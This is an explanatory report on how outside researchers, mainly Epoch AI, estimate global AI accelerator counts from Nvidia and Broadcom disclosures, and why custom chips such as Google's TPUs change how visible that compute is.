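# How the Shift to Custom Chips Affects Outside Estimates of the World's AI Compute

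## What outsiders are trying to count, and why custom chips are harder to see

AI accelerators are data-centre chips that do the calculations for training and running artificial-intelligence models. Their number and speed limit how large a model a company can train and how many people can use it at once. Chip companies do not consistently publish how many they sell, so the public totals are outsiders' estimates. Many of these come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its open database, *AI Chip Sales*, combines earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage into a quarterly count for each type of chip.

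Forecasters use such counts to judge how long AI can keep growing at its present pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power with the world total and suggests that the two developers could run out of room to outgrow the rest of the industry within a few years. Officials who write export controls want to know how much computing power a rival country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter analysis from April 2026, argues that a government debating whether to tighten its rules on chips ought to know what those chips enable. Energy planners can use a chip count to estimate electricity demand. When Epoch AI released its database in January 2026, it put the hardware's power needs at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits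 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

### From designer to data centre

A merchant GPU (graphics processing unit) is an accelerator that its maker sells on the open market. Nvidia is the largest seller, and AMD is another. A custom chip, also called an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is an accelerator that one company designs or commissions for itself, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) or Amazon's Trainium. The largest cloud and data-centre companies, including Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers.

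Nvidia designs its GPUs, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. TSMC then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a packaging process called CoWoS. Nvidia sells the finished GPUs to cloud companies and to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and the servers go into data centres. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, separately from networking revenue, and usually comments on which chips brought it in, so outsiders can estimate the number sold by dividing revenue by price.

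A TPU passes through one more company, the American chip company Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Google sets the architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom and does not disclose how many. The money first becomes public in Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue, which Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts at $16.7 billion for the company's third fiscal quarter of 2026. That figure includes networking chips as well as custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs and sells to several customers. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that on that quarter's earnings call, chief executive Hock Tan described rising shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI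 and Meta. An estimator has to work out Google's share of the $16.7 billion before dividing it by a chip price.

Broadcom's revenue no longer covers every TPU. In January 2026, *客製化晶片放量 市調機構：ASIC 出貨量到2027年將成長三倍*, published by 聯合新聞網, the news site of Taiwan's United Daily News group, carried a forecast from the research firm Counterpoint. The forecast described Google as splitting its eighth TPU generation between two design partners, with Broadcom working on the training chip and MediaTek of Taiwan on a chip for running models. At the data-centre end, Google reports capital spending, but as one sum for buildings, servers and everything else. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* puts the five hyperscalers' capital spending at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total doesn't show how many chips they bought.

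Most GPUs and custom chips are packaged by the same company, TSMC, so packaging is one of the few places where an outsider might count Nvidia's chips and Google's by the same method. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects TSMC to package 85.8% of the high-end accelerators that ship in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

### A common unit

Accelerators differ in speed by more than a factor of ten, so adding up chips says little about computing power. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. (Eight-bit numbers are a low-precision format that is now common in AI work.) Google's TPU v7 can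 perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so

1,000,000 TPU v7 chips × 2.3 = 2,300,000 H100e.

The adjustment can also lower a chip's count. In Epoch AI's quarterly table, generated in January 2026, a Trainium2 counts as about 0.67 of an H100. An H20, a GPU that Nvidia weakened to comply with US rules on exports to China, counts as about 0.15.

H100e measures rated speed, which leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI has tried to account for both in a separate index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent. By that index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The choice of measure also changes each chip's apparent share of the total. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*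 (2026), a Russian report on the analysis, Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up about 73% of capacity on the agent index but only 50% on peak operations. However, in a test of the index with the model Kimi K3, the real throughput of one Blackwell system was about half the calculated value. H100e is still more convenient for counting because it can be calculated from a chip's published specification alone, but two fleets with the same H100e can do quite different amounts of work.

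### Made, delivered, operating

Chips that TSMC has finished may not have been sold, and chips that have been sold may be sitting in a warehouse. Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker, publishes separate figures for units produced and units sold, but few companies do. Epoch AI aims to count chips that sellers have delivered, whether or not they are running. That count was about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those would have been running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. The actual lag is uncertain but has probably shrunk. The cloud company CoreWeave reported installation times of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of that year. Sellers may also book revenue before a cloud company takes delivery, which further lengthens the time between recorded sale and operation.

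All of these figures are for the stock, the total computing power of the accelerators delivered to date, minus those that owners have retired. (Epoch AI does not subtract retirements, reasoning that recent chips so outnumber old ones that it hardly matters.) Sales are measured separately, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The stock grew faster than that for a while, roughly tripling in 2025, because it was still small compared with new sales. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth will settle towards the same rate, and its growth of 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026 fits that pattern.

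Epoch AI estimated that about 12 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025, and multiplying that by 2.6 for a year's growth gives about 31 million for mid-2026. Quarterly sales can also be used to estimate the total. The stock rose from about 16 million to about 20 million in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year, the next two quarters added about 5 million and 6.3 million, which also brings the total to about 31 million. Both calculations use Epoch AI's rounded numbers, so their agreement shows that the numbers are consistent with one another but does not independently confirm them.

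Estimates like these are easily repeated without their units or dates. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a news feature of August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cited Epoch AI for "about 20 million AI chips" in the world's data centres and expected the number to double every nine months. The figure looks like the end-2025 stock in H100e without the unit or date, and nine months is Epoch AI's doubling time for the computing power sold each quarter.

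### Owner, user and place

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million (range 1.0 to 2.5 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The rest served Google's cloud customers and products outside the laboratory. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e but owned very little, since it rents from Microsoft, Oracle and others. Judging which developer can train the largest model therefore requires figures for users. Market power in cloud computing depends on ownership, and the five hyperscalers held 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

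Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ widely, partly because they count different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the stock at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. About 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in China, according to the import database listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records and domestic production data. ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate of 2.7 million H100e, which includes smuggled chips and rented Western capacity, would be about 13% of the end-2025 stock.

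### Five tests of visibility

Custom chips are "harder to see" in some respects and not in others, so it helps to break visibility into five tests.

The width of the interval comes first. Epoch AI states most of its estimates with a 90% interval, the range that it believes has a 90% chance of holding the true value. To make one, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains, its staff run a model many times, draw the uncertain inputs afresh each time, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. Epoch AI's estimates for the second quarter of 2024 give an idea of the spread:

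| Chip | Units, central estimate | 90% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 649,000 | 552,000–762,000 | 1.4 |
| Google TPU v5e | 375,000 | 255,000–528,000 | 2.1 |
| Google TPU v5p | 145,000 | 98,000–198,000 | 2.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 100,000 | 87,500–125,000 | 1.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 125,000 | none | – |

Huawei's interval in the table looks as tight as Nvidia's, but Epoch AI warns that its Huawei numbers aren't based on a revenue model and calls those intervals "relatively unprincipled". Trainium2 has no interval because there was too little evidence to model one, and Epoch AI has the least confidence in its estimates for Amazon's chips. The TPU rows probably overstate the uncertainty for Google, since some of their width comes from dividing a single revenue total among several TPU models. For all TPUs together at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's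 interval ran from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, a ratio of about 1.5.

Bias, the second test, is a persistent error in one direction, and an interval does not account for bias caused by something the model leaves out. Epoch AI does not count the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which lowers its total. It justifies the omission by their small numbers compared with Google's and Amazon's. That justification will weaken if Counterpoint is right that both companies' chips will ship in significant volume by 2027.

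Delay is the time between a chip's delivery and the day when outsiders can count it. Nvidia and Broadcom both report quarterly, so the delay is about the same for TPUs as for GPUs. Epoch AI published its estimate of Broadcom's third-quarter TPU shipments, about 800,000 chips or 2 million H100e, on 4 November 2026. When a company builds chips for its own use and no supplier's accounts reveal the volume, outsiders can't count them until the company chooses to talk about them.

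Custom chips have so far been easier than Nvidia's to attribute, meaning to assign to an owner, a user and a place. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon, though Epoch AI plans to revisit this rule now that Broadcom has begun to sell TPUs to outsiders such as Anthropic. Nvidia's chips go to many buyers in many countries. Nvidia reports only 2.2% of its revenue as sales to Chinese customers, but DIGITIMES estimated in December 2026 that the true Chinese share of its data-centre business is 15–25%, including smuggled chips, data centres that Chinese companies build abroad and capacity that they rent there.

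The last test is whether an independent figure exists to check an estimate against. Such figures exist for Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI could compare these with its modelled estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Google has published nothing comparable for TPUs. Amazon has disclosed a volume for Trainium2, but Epoch AI's estimate is based mainly on that disclosure, so it cannot also be used to check the estimate.

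Agreement between two outside estimates is weaker evidence than a company's own count. ChinaTalk's second author estimated 2.8 million H100e from the workloads that China's AI services must run, without having seen the supply-side figure of 2.7 million. But the demand estimate divides a minimum of about 558,000 H100e by the share of the fleet in use at any moment, which the author sets at 20% within a plausible range of 10–30%. The ends of that range give about 5.6 million and 1.9 million, so the method would have been compatible with a wide spread of supply figures.

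### How large the shift is

On 1 December 2026 DIGITIMES forecast that AI accelerator shipments will rise from 15.8 million in 2026 to 26 million in 2027. According to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, the forecast gives Nvidia 33.1% of the 2027 total and ASICs about 60%, which would put ASICs ahead of GPUs for the first time. DIGITIMES had lowered its figure for Nvidia by 500,000 chips, citing tighter US export rules and the hyperscalers' growing use of their own chips. TrendForce, another Taiwanese research firm, also expects ASIC shipments to double in 2027 and to outpace GPUs into 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：明年AI ASIC出貨動能超越 GPU AI伺服器看增三成*, but it still regards Nvidia as the dominant supplier.

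DIGITIMES's "ASIC" category is broader than "custom chip". Its September edition, which 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU* summarised in more detail, forecast 25.951 million accelerators in 2027, of which 15.262 million were ASICs. Of the other 10.689 million, Nvidia accounts for 9.096 million, which leaves 1.593 million for AMD and every other GPU maker. The forecast for Huawei alone is 2.1 million, so DIGITIMES must count Huawei's chips as ASICs. Yet Huawei supplies its Ascend chips to customers across China, which makes them closer to merchant accelerators than to a hyperscaler's private design. Moving them out of the ASIC count lowers the ASIC share from 59% to 51%. Doing the same for other Chinese chipmakers that sell to outside customers, such as Cambricon, would lower it further, but the summary gives no number for them.

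If the forecast holds, about half of the accelerator units shipped in 2027 may be custom chips in the narrower sense. Nvidia's position was much stronger when measured by the computing power of all chips delivered so far, at over 60% of the total in Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates. In the September forecast, Google accounts for 8.0 million of the 13.2 million ASICs that are not Huawei's, and Amazon for another 2.55 million. Together they make up about four in five of those chips. Google publishes no TPU volumes, and Epoch AI finds Amazon's chips the hardest to estimate.

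## How Nvidia's published figures are turned into chip counts

To estimate chip counts, Epoch AI takes the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division, keeps the part that comes from computing hardware, splits that part among the chip generations on sale, and divides each share by an estimated price. Nvidia reports the division's revenue to the nearest million dollars. The split is based mostly on remarks by Nvidia's executives, and the prices are based on press reports and analysts' estimates, so most of the error comes from those two steps.

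### From revenue to units

The data-centre division sells Nvidia's mainstream AI chips and the equipment around them, but not its gaming cards or its chips for self-driving cars. In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, it took in $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion was "compute". The rest was networking (the cables, switches and other parts that connect accelerators to one another), which Epoch AI excludes. Compute revenue includes some software and cloud services, worth about $2 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of it is hardware.

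Nvidia does not regularly publish sales by chip, but its executives usually comment on the mix when they present results. They said that sales of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper (the H100 and H200), were $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue. In the next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. Epoch AI uses such remarks to estimate each chip's share of sales in each quarter. Where Nvidia gives no breakdown, Epoch AI groups similar chips, counting the H200 as an H100 and the rarer B100 as a B200. It counts sales of the L40, a lower-grade model, as zero.

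Prices are the weakest input. In September 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that H100s were selling for $20,000–23,000. Six months earlier CNBC had reported analysts' estimates of $25,000–40,000, without making clear whether they meant a bare GPU or a GPU's share of a whole server. One estimate puts the price of an eight-GPU H100 server about 38% above the price of its GPUs. Nvidia earns that premium only on the servers it sells complete, and server makers assemble or sell most of the others. Epoch AI uses price ranges wide enough to allow for this rather than modeling the server market. Its ranges are $25,000–32,000 for a Hopper GPU sold in 2024 and $22,000–30,000 for one sold in 2025.

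Blackwell is harder to price because most buyers take it in racks of 72 GPUs, called NVL72. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of B200s costs $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of that money goes to Nvidia's networking business, and when a cloud company or server maker assembles the rack itself, Nvidia isn't paid for the ordinary parts. Networking was 18% of data-centre revenue in one quarter, and Epoch AI treats that as a rough ceiling on its share of a rack's price. Subtracting 18% from SemiAnalysis's figures leaves $36,000–40,000 per GPU. Epoch AI first settled on $35,000–40,000 for the B200, then widened the range to $33,000–42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

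The B300, an upgrade of the B200 released in 2025, has about 100 gigabytes more memory. At $15 per gigabyte, that costs Nvidia $1,500 more per chip, which adds about $6,000 to the price at a gross margin of 75% (the share of the price left after production costs). Using this and reported rack prices, Epoch AI estimates that a B300 sells for $38,000–49,000.

Analysts can also estimate a chip's price from its production cost. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000–32,000 if Nvidia's margin is 75–80%. It considers this method less credible than financial reporting, partly because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on a particular GPU. For Google's TPUs, however, Epoch AI estimates prices mainly from a production-cost model and an assumed margin.

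### One quarter worked through

The quarter from August to October 2025 is a good example because Nvidia later disclosed unit totals that end at the same point. According to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, data-centre revenue was $51.21 billion, of which $43.03 billion was compute and $8.19 billion networking. Assuming 97% of compute revenue came from hardware, hardware revenue was $41.7 billion.

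VectorShift, which publishes summaries of earnings calls, puts that quarter's revenue at about $2 billion for Hopper and $50 million for the H20. Subtracting both leaves $39.7 billion for Blackwell. Epoch AI interprets Nvidia's commentary to mean that the B300 made up two-thirds of that. The calculation uses the geometric mean of each price range (the square root of the product of the low and high prices) as the middle price.

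| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Middle price | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.5 billion | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 | 613,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 355,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | $22,000–30,000 | $25,700 | 78,000 |
| H20 | $0.05 billion | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 | 4,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | | 1,050,000 |

The same revenue corresponds to 1.19 million chips if every price is at the bottom of its range and 0.93 million if every price is at the top. The other assumptions affect the total much less. Using 95% or 99% for the hardware share changes it by about 2%, and moving $2 billion from the B300 to the B200 adds about 7,000 chips. A mistake in the split between Hopper and Blackwell would have a larger effect on computing power, because a Blackwell GPU is much faster.

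Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in the last week of January, April, July and October. To compare Nvidia's chip counts with other companies' figures, Epoch AI interpolates them to calendar quarters.

### The check against Huang's totals

In late 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave shipment totals of 4 million for Hopper and 3 million for Blackwell. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell by Huang's figures. These errors nearly cancel in the combined count, 6.84 million against 7 million, but not in H100-equivalents, because Blackwell is the faster chip.

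Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, counting each logic die as a GPU. A Blackwell package, the finished unit that Nvidia sells, contains two of these dies. Epoch AI counts packages, and its prices are also per package, so it halves his number. Multiplying the 6 million by the speed of a package would give twice Blackwell's real computing power. The same confusion could arise with later statements. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028. If she was counting dies, and each package still holds two, that is 1 million packages.

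Rounding could explain the Hopper gap, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million, but not the Blackwell gap. The model's 2.54 million Blackwell packages contain 5.1 million dies, which rounds to 5 million rather than 6 million. Even 5.5 million dies, the lowest number that rounds to 6 million, would mean 2.75 million packages, 8% more than the model has.

Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may be slightly too high, which is plausible. At the middle prices, the model's Blackwell units account for about $100 billion, an average of $39,400 each. If the same revenue came from 3 million units, the average would be about $33,400. That is within the range of analysts' figures, as HSBC estimated a price of $60,000–70,000 for the GB200, a module with two Blackwell GPUs and one central processor, or $30,000–35,000 per GPU. Epoch AI may also have underestimated the share of standalone B200s and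 the less powerful B100s, which are cheaper than the rack versions it uses for its prices.

Another possible cause is that Epoch AI assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. The surplus of 0.3 million Hoppers is worth roughly $9 billion. Moving that revenue to Blackwell would add only about 0.22 million units, half of what is missing, so price estimates would still have to be lower to explain the rest. Epoch AI left the difference unresolved because it wanted a model it could keep running after October 2025.

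Huang also put Hopper's revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU for his total of 4 million. Epoch AI's own allocation gives Hopper about $126 billion. That would mean 5 million GPUs at $25,000 each, but an average of $30,000 gives 4.2 million, which is consistent with Huang's total. Some of the extra $26 billion may come from complete servers, software, or the L40 sales that the model counts as Hopper. One analyst had forecast $2–3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, which is far too little to explain the difference.

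The Hopper check is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI had already used Huang's total to set its price assumptions. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a bug found in January 2026 had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosed number, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the cumulative count hardly changed. Epoch AI gives no sign of a similar adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% miss is the better guide to how far off the method can be for a chip generation without such a correction, even for the company with the most informative disclosures.

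The totals were voluntary remarks in round numbers. They cover one date and exclude the chips Nvidia sold in China, such as the H20. Analysts estimated that about 1 million H20s shipped in 2024. Mint (2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after the disclosure of personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct. His resignation gives no reason to doubt his unit figures, but no rule obliges Kress, now interim chief executive, or a permanent successor to update them.

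In a class action that is still open, investors claim that Nvidia's public remarks in 2017 and 2018 misled them about its distributors' inventory and about demand from cryptocurrency miners. A US court certified the class in March 2026.

### What changed in 2026

Nvidia reported revenue for five markets until January 2026. Since the following quarter it has reported two, data centre and "edge computing", which covers PCs, game consoles, cars and robots. Our World in Data (2026) compared eight quarters that Nvidia has published in both forms and found that edge-computing revenue equals the sum of the old categories other than data centre. The data-centre figures therefore remain comparable across the change, and the first step of the method still works.

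The compute figure is harder to find because Nvidia's new table splits data-centre revenue by type of buyer, into "hyperscale" and "AI clouds, industrial and enterprise", instead of by product. When Nvidia introduced the table in May 2026, Kress still gave compute revenue of $60 billion and networking revenue of $15 billion "for your models" on the call, according to the transcript on Futu, an online brokerage. In her prepared remarks in August, she said only that networking had grown 18% from the previous quarter. That growth implies networking revenue of about $17.7 billion, which leaves about $71 billion of the $89.0 billion for compute, give or take half a billion because the May figures were rounded.

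An estimator who has only the data-centre total must assume compute's share of it, which adds some error. Compute was 89% of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2025, 84% in the quarter to October 2025 and 80% in the quarter to April 2026, partly because Blackwell racks contain more networking equipment. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026. If compute's share stayed at 80%, compute revenue was $86 billion. An estimator who assumed the 84% of a year earlier would get $90 billion, and so 5% more chips. That error is smaller than the uncertainty about prices. The filings also contain a figure labelled "Compute & Networking", $106 billion in that quarter, which is easy to mistake for compute revenue but includes networking and automotive products.

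A new chip generation makes the counts even less certain. Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, brought in nearly $20 billion of the $107.6 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion in* (2026). Far fewer press reports and analysts' estimates exist for the price of a Rubin GPU than for Hopper prices, but two remarks from the August call give a rough upper limit. Kress put Nvidia's revenue opportunity at about $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin, and said that a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. Together these imply about $113,000 per GPU, but that figure also covers central processors, networking and other equipment. At $113,000 each, $20 billion corresponds to about 180,000 GPUs. If a Rubin GPU cost no more than a B300, the same revenue would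 correspond to about 460,000. The true number is probably in between, and narrowing it down requires better price evidence.

Nvidia also earns a growing share of its compute revenue from products that aren't GPUs. Its Grace central processors brought in more than $5 billion in the year to July 2026, and Kress expects revenue from such processors to more than double in fiscal 2028. Nvidia has begun making racks of Groq processors, which are designed to run models quickly. It also plans to take a share of the rent that some cloud companies earn on its hardware. Epoch AI's assumption that 95–99% of compute revenue comes from hardware could hold for some time, but hardware revenue will be a less reliable indicator of GPU revenue.

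Nvidia's prices will also change at the start of fiscal 2028. Memory has become much more expensive, and Nvidia has been absorbing part of the cost on existing orders, which it expects to lower its gross margin to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027. If GPU prices rise 10% and an estimator keeps using the old price, the chip count will be 10% too high.

Nvidia's filings offer a view of future supply through its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to US regulators, puts these at $119 billion in April 2026. By October they had reached $390 billion, of which $203 billion falls due in fiscal 2028. The total can't be converted into a chip count because it combines memory, packaging and other inputs, Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of the orders, and the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts.

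The commitments still provide a check on Nvidia's revenue forecast. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, from about $424 billion to about $740 billion. At its expected gross margin of 72–73% for that year, producing those goods would cost $200–208 billion, about the same as the purchases due. Some of the purchases will go into chips sold later, so the comparison is rough, but Nvidia appears to have secured the supplier capacity its forecast requires.

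### Direct customers and owners

US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that brings in at least 10% of its revenue, though not the customer's name. Nvidia applies this rule to its direct customers, which buy from it without an intermediary. In the quarter to April 2026, three of them accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of its revenue. Some of the three may be hyperscalers, but Nvidia's direct customers also include distributors, companies that make graphics cards, and manufacturers that build servers for others.

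A hyperscaler can buy GPUs from Nvidia and have a manufacturer install them, or it can order finished servers from a manufacturer that buys the GPUs itself. In the second case, the manufacturer is the direct customer, and the hyperscaler that owns the chips is an indirect one. A company that rents the chips to run its models may be neither. Nvidia says in the April filing that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia also says that some indirect customers each represent 10% or more of its revenue, but it has to estimate their purchases from order information, product specifications and internal sales data.

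Direct customers' shares of Nvidia's revenue can swing sharply from one quarter to the next. Nvidia (2026) reports only one direct customer above 10% for the quarter to July 2026, at 16%, but for the first half of the year the three largest were at 16%, 15% and 13%. These figures are consistent only if the customer that accounted for 21% of revenue in the April quarter fell below 10% in the July quarter. A change that large seems more likely to reflect who placed the orders than who wanted the chips.

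Revenue by region has the same weakness, because Nvidia assigns each sale to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. Sales to Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion between the April and July quarters, while US sales fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. Taiwanese manufacturers probably handled a larger share of the orders for foreign data centres, since Taiwan's own demand is very unlikely to have more than doubled in that time. Nvidia estimates in *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, that 76% of data-centre revenue from customers based in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

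The new table by type of buyer is better suited to studying ownership. In the October quarter, hyperscale buyers accounted for $60.1 billion and the rest of the data-centre business for $47.5 billion. But Nvidia decides which group each buyer belongs to, and in the July quarter it moved one unnamed company into the hyperscale group because the company's business model had changed. As a result, Nvidia revised its sales outside the hyperscale group for the quarter to January 2026 from $28.5 billion to $20.1 billion, which raised hyperscale revenue for that quarter by $8.4 billion, or 25%.

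The categories don't show who uses the chips either. Kress said in August that part of the growth outside the hyperscale group came from hyperscalers renting capacity from smaller cloud companies.

### Chinese demand

Governments care most about the difference between the buyer on Nvidia's books and the eventual user when China is involved. Companies with headquarters in China or Hong Kong accounted for $4.6 billion (5.6%) of Nvidia's revenue in the April 2026 quarter and $7.9 billion (8.2%) in the July quarter. Both shares are higher than the 2.2% that DIGITIMES gave as the reported figure in December, but that figure may refer to a later quarter or a narrower category of sales.

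Even the higher shares don't measure how many accelerators Nvidia sent to China. In the July quarter, its licensed sales of H200s to customers there were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, so most of the $7.9 billion must have come from something else. Part of it was probably gaming and other edge products, and some may have been equipment that Chinese or Hong Kong companies bought for use elsewhere.

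DIGITIMES estimates the Chinese share at 15–25% of data-centre revenue, which would be $16–27 billion in the October quarter. Its analyst Weng Shu-ting presented this as a rough total for smuggling, building abroad and renting. 聯合新聞網, which reported her remarks, gives no separate figure for any of them, so the range is difficult to check. The range also combines different kinds of access. A smuggled GPU is in China and has a Chinese owner, but a rented one may be in Malaysia and belong to a local cloud company.

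Smuggling changes how many chips each country has but not the worldwide count, because Nvidia records the revenue from a GPU wherever the chip ends up. An estimator who adds smuggled chips to China's total has to subtract them from another country's to avoid counting them twice.

The worldwide count may not change much at first under tighter controls either. DIGITIMES expects a November 2026 US export rule to close off much of this demand, but Nvidia still can't make enough GPUs for everyone who wants them. Weng therefore expects Nvidia to sell the affected chips to other customers for the rest of 2026, and delayed or cancelled orders to have no effect until at least the first quarter of 2027.

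## Estimating Google's TPUs from Broadcom's revenue

Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs by subtracting sales of networking equipment and other customers' XPUs from Broadcom's AI revenue, then dividing the rest by an estimated price per chip, much as it does for Nvidia. TPU prices are harder to find than Nvidia's because Google has been the main buyer and negotiates them privately.

### Google's part of the revenue

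Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, which ended in early November of that year. Its executives said on earnings calls that XPUs made up roughly 65–70% of AI revenue, which implies XPU revenue of $8–8.5 billion. Broadcom's two main XPU customers that year were Google and Meta, and Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Epoch AI subtracts Meta's spending and attributes the remaining $7–7.5 billion to Google.

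The subtraction could be wrong in either direction. If Meta spent part of its $987 million on networking equipment, Epoch AI has deducted too much. It may also have deducted too little, because Broadcom had other customers. In Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the earnings call for the third quarter of fiscal 2025, Broadcom describes three existing XPU customers and a fourth that had just placed production orders. Any XPUs that a third customer bought in 2024 are still part of Google's estimated total. The error from Meta's networking purchases can't exceed $987 million, or about 14% of that total, but no public figure limits the error from other customers.

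Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Executives put the XPU share at 65% in the third quarter, and applying that to the whole year gives $13 billion. For Google's part of the $13 billion, Epoch AI uses three estimates:

- Google's capital spending rose from $52 billion in 2024 to $91–93 billion in 2025. If its spending with Broadcom grew at the same rate, it reached $12–13 billion.
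- Analysts' estimates suggest that Google accounted for about 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue, or roughly $12 billion. HSBC's forecast of 78% for 2026, when Broadcom was due to expand its work for other customers, suggests that the 2025 share was at least 85%.
- Other analysts' models put Google's spending at $11–13 billion.

These estimates agree but are not independent. The analysts presumably start from the same Broadcom disclosures as Epoch AI. The estimate based on capital spending assumes that Google spent a constant share of its budget on TPUs, and its upper end would leave no XPU revenue for Meta and the others. The best-supported figure for 2025 is therefore the ceiling of about $13 billion. The usual estimate of $12 billion depends on a judgement about how much to deduct from that ceiling.

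### Cost, margin and price

Epoch AI estimates what each TPU generation costs Broadcom to make and adds Broadcom's profit. Its bill of materials has four parts: the logic die, the high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's packaging, and a remainder that covers power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing. The cost of the die depends on wafer prices, the size of the die and the yield (the proportion of dies that work). Epoch AI takes these inputs from press reports, industry analysts and TSMC's disclosures. It leaves out networking because Broadcom counts it separately from XPU revenue.

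The price is the production cost divided by one minus the gross margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,000 at a margin of 50%, $2,500 at 60% and about $2,860 at 65%.

| TPU | Cost to make | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

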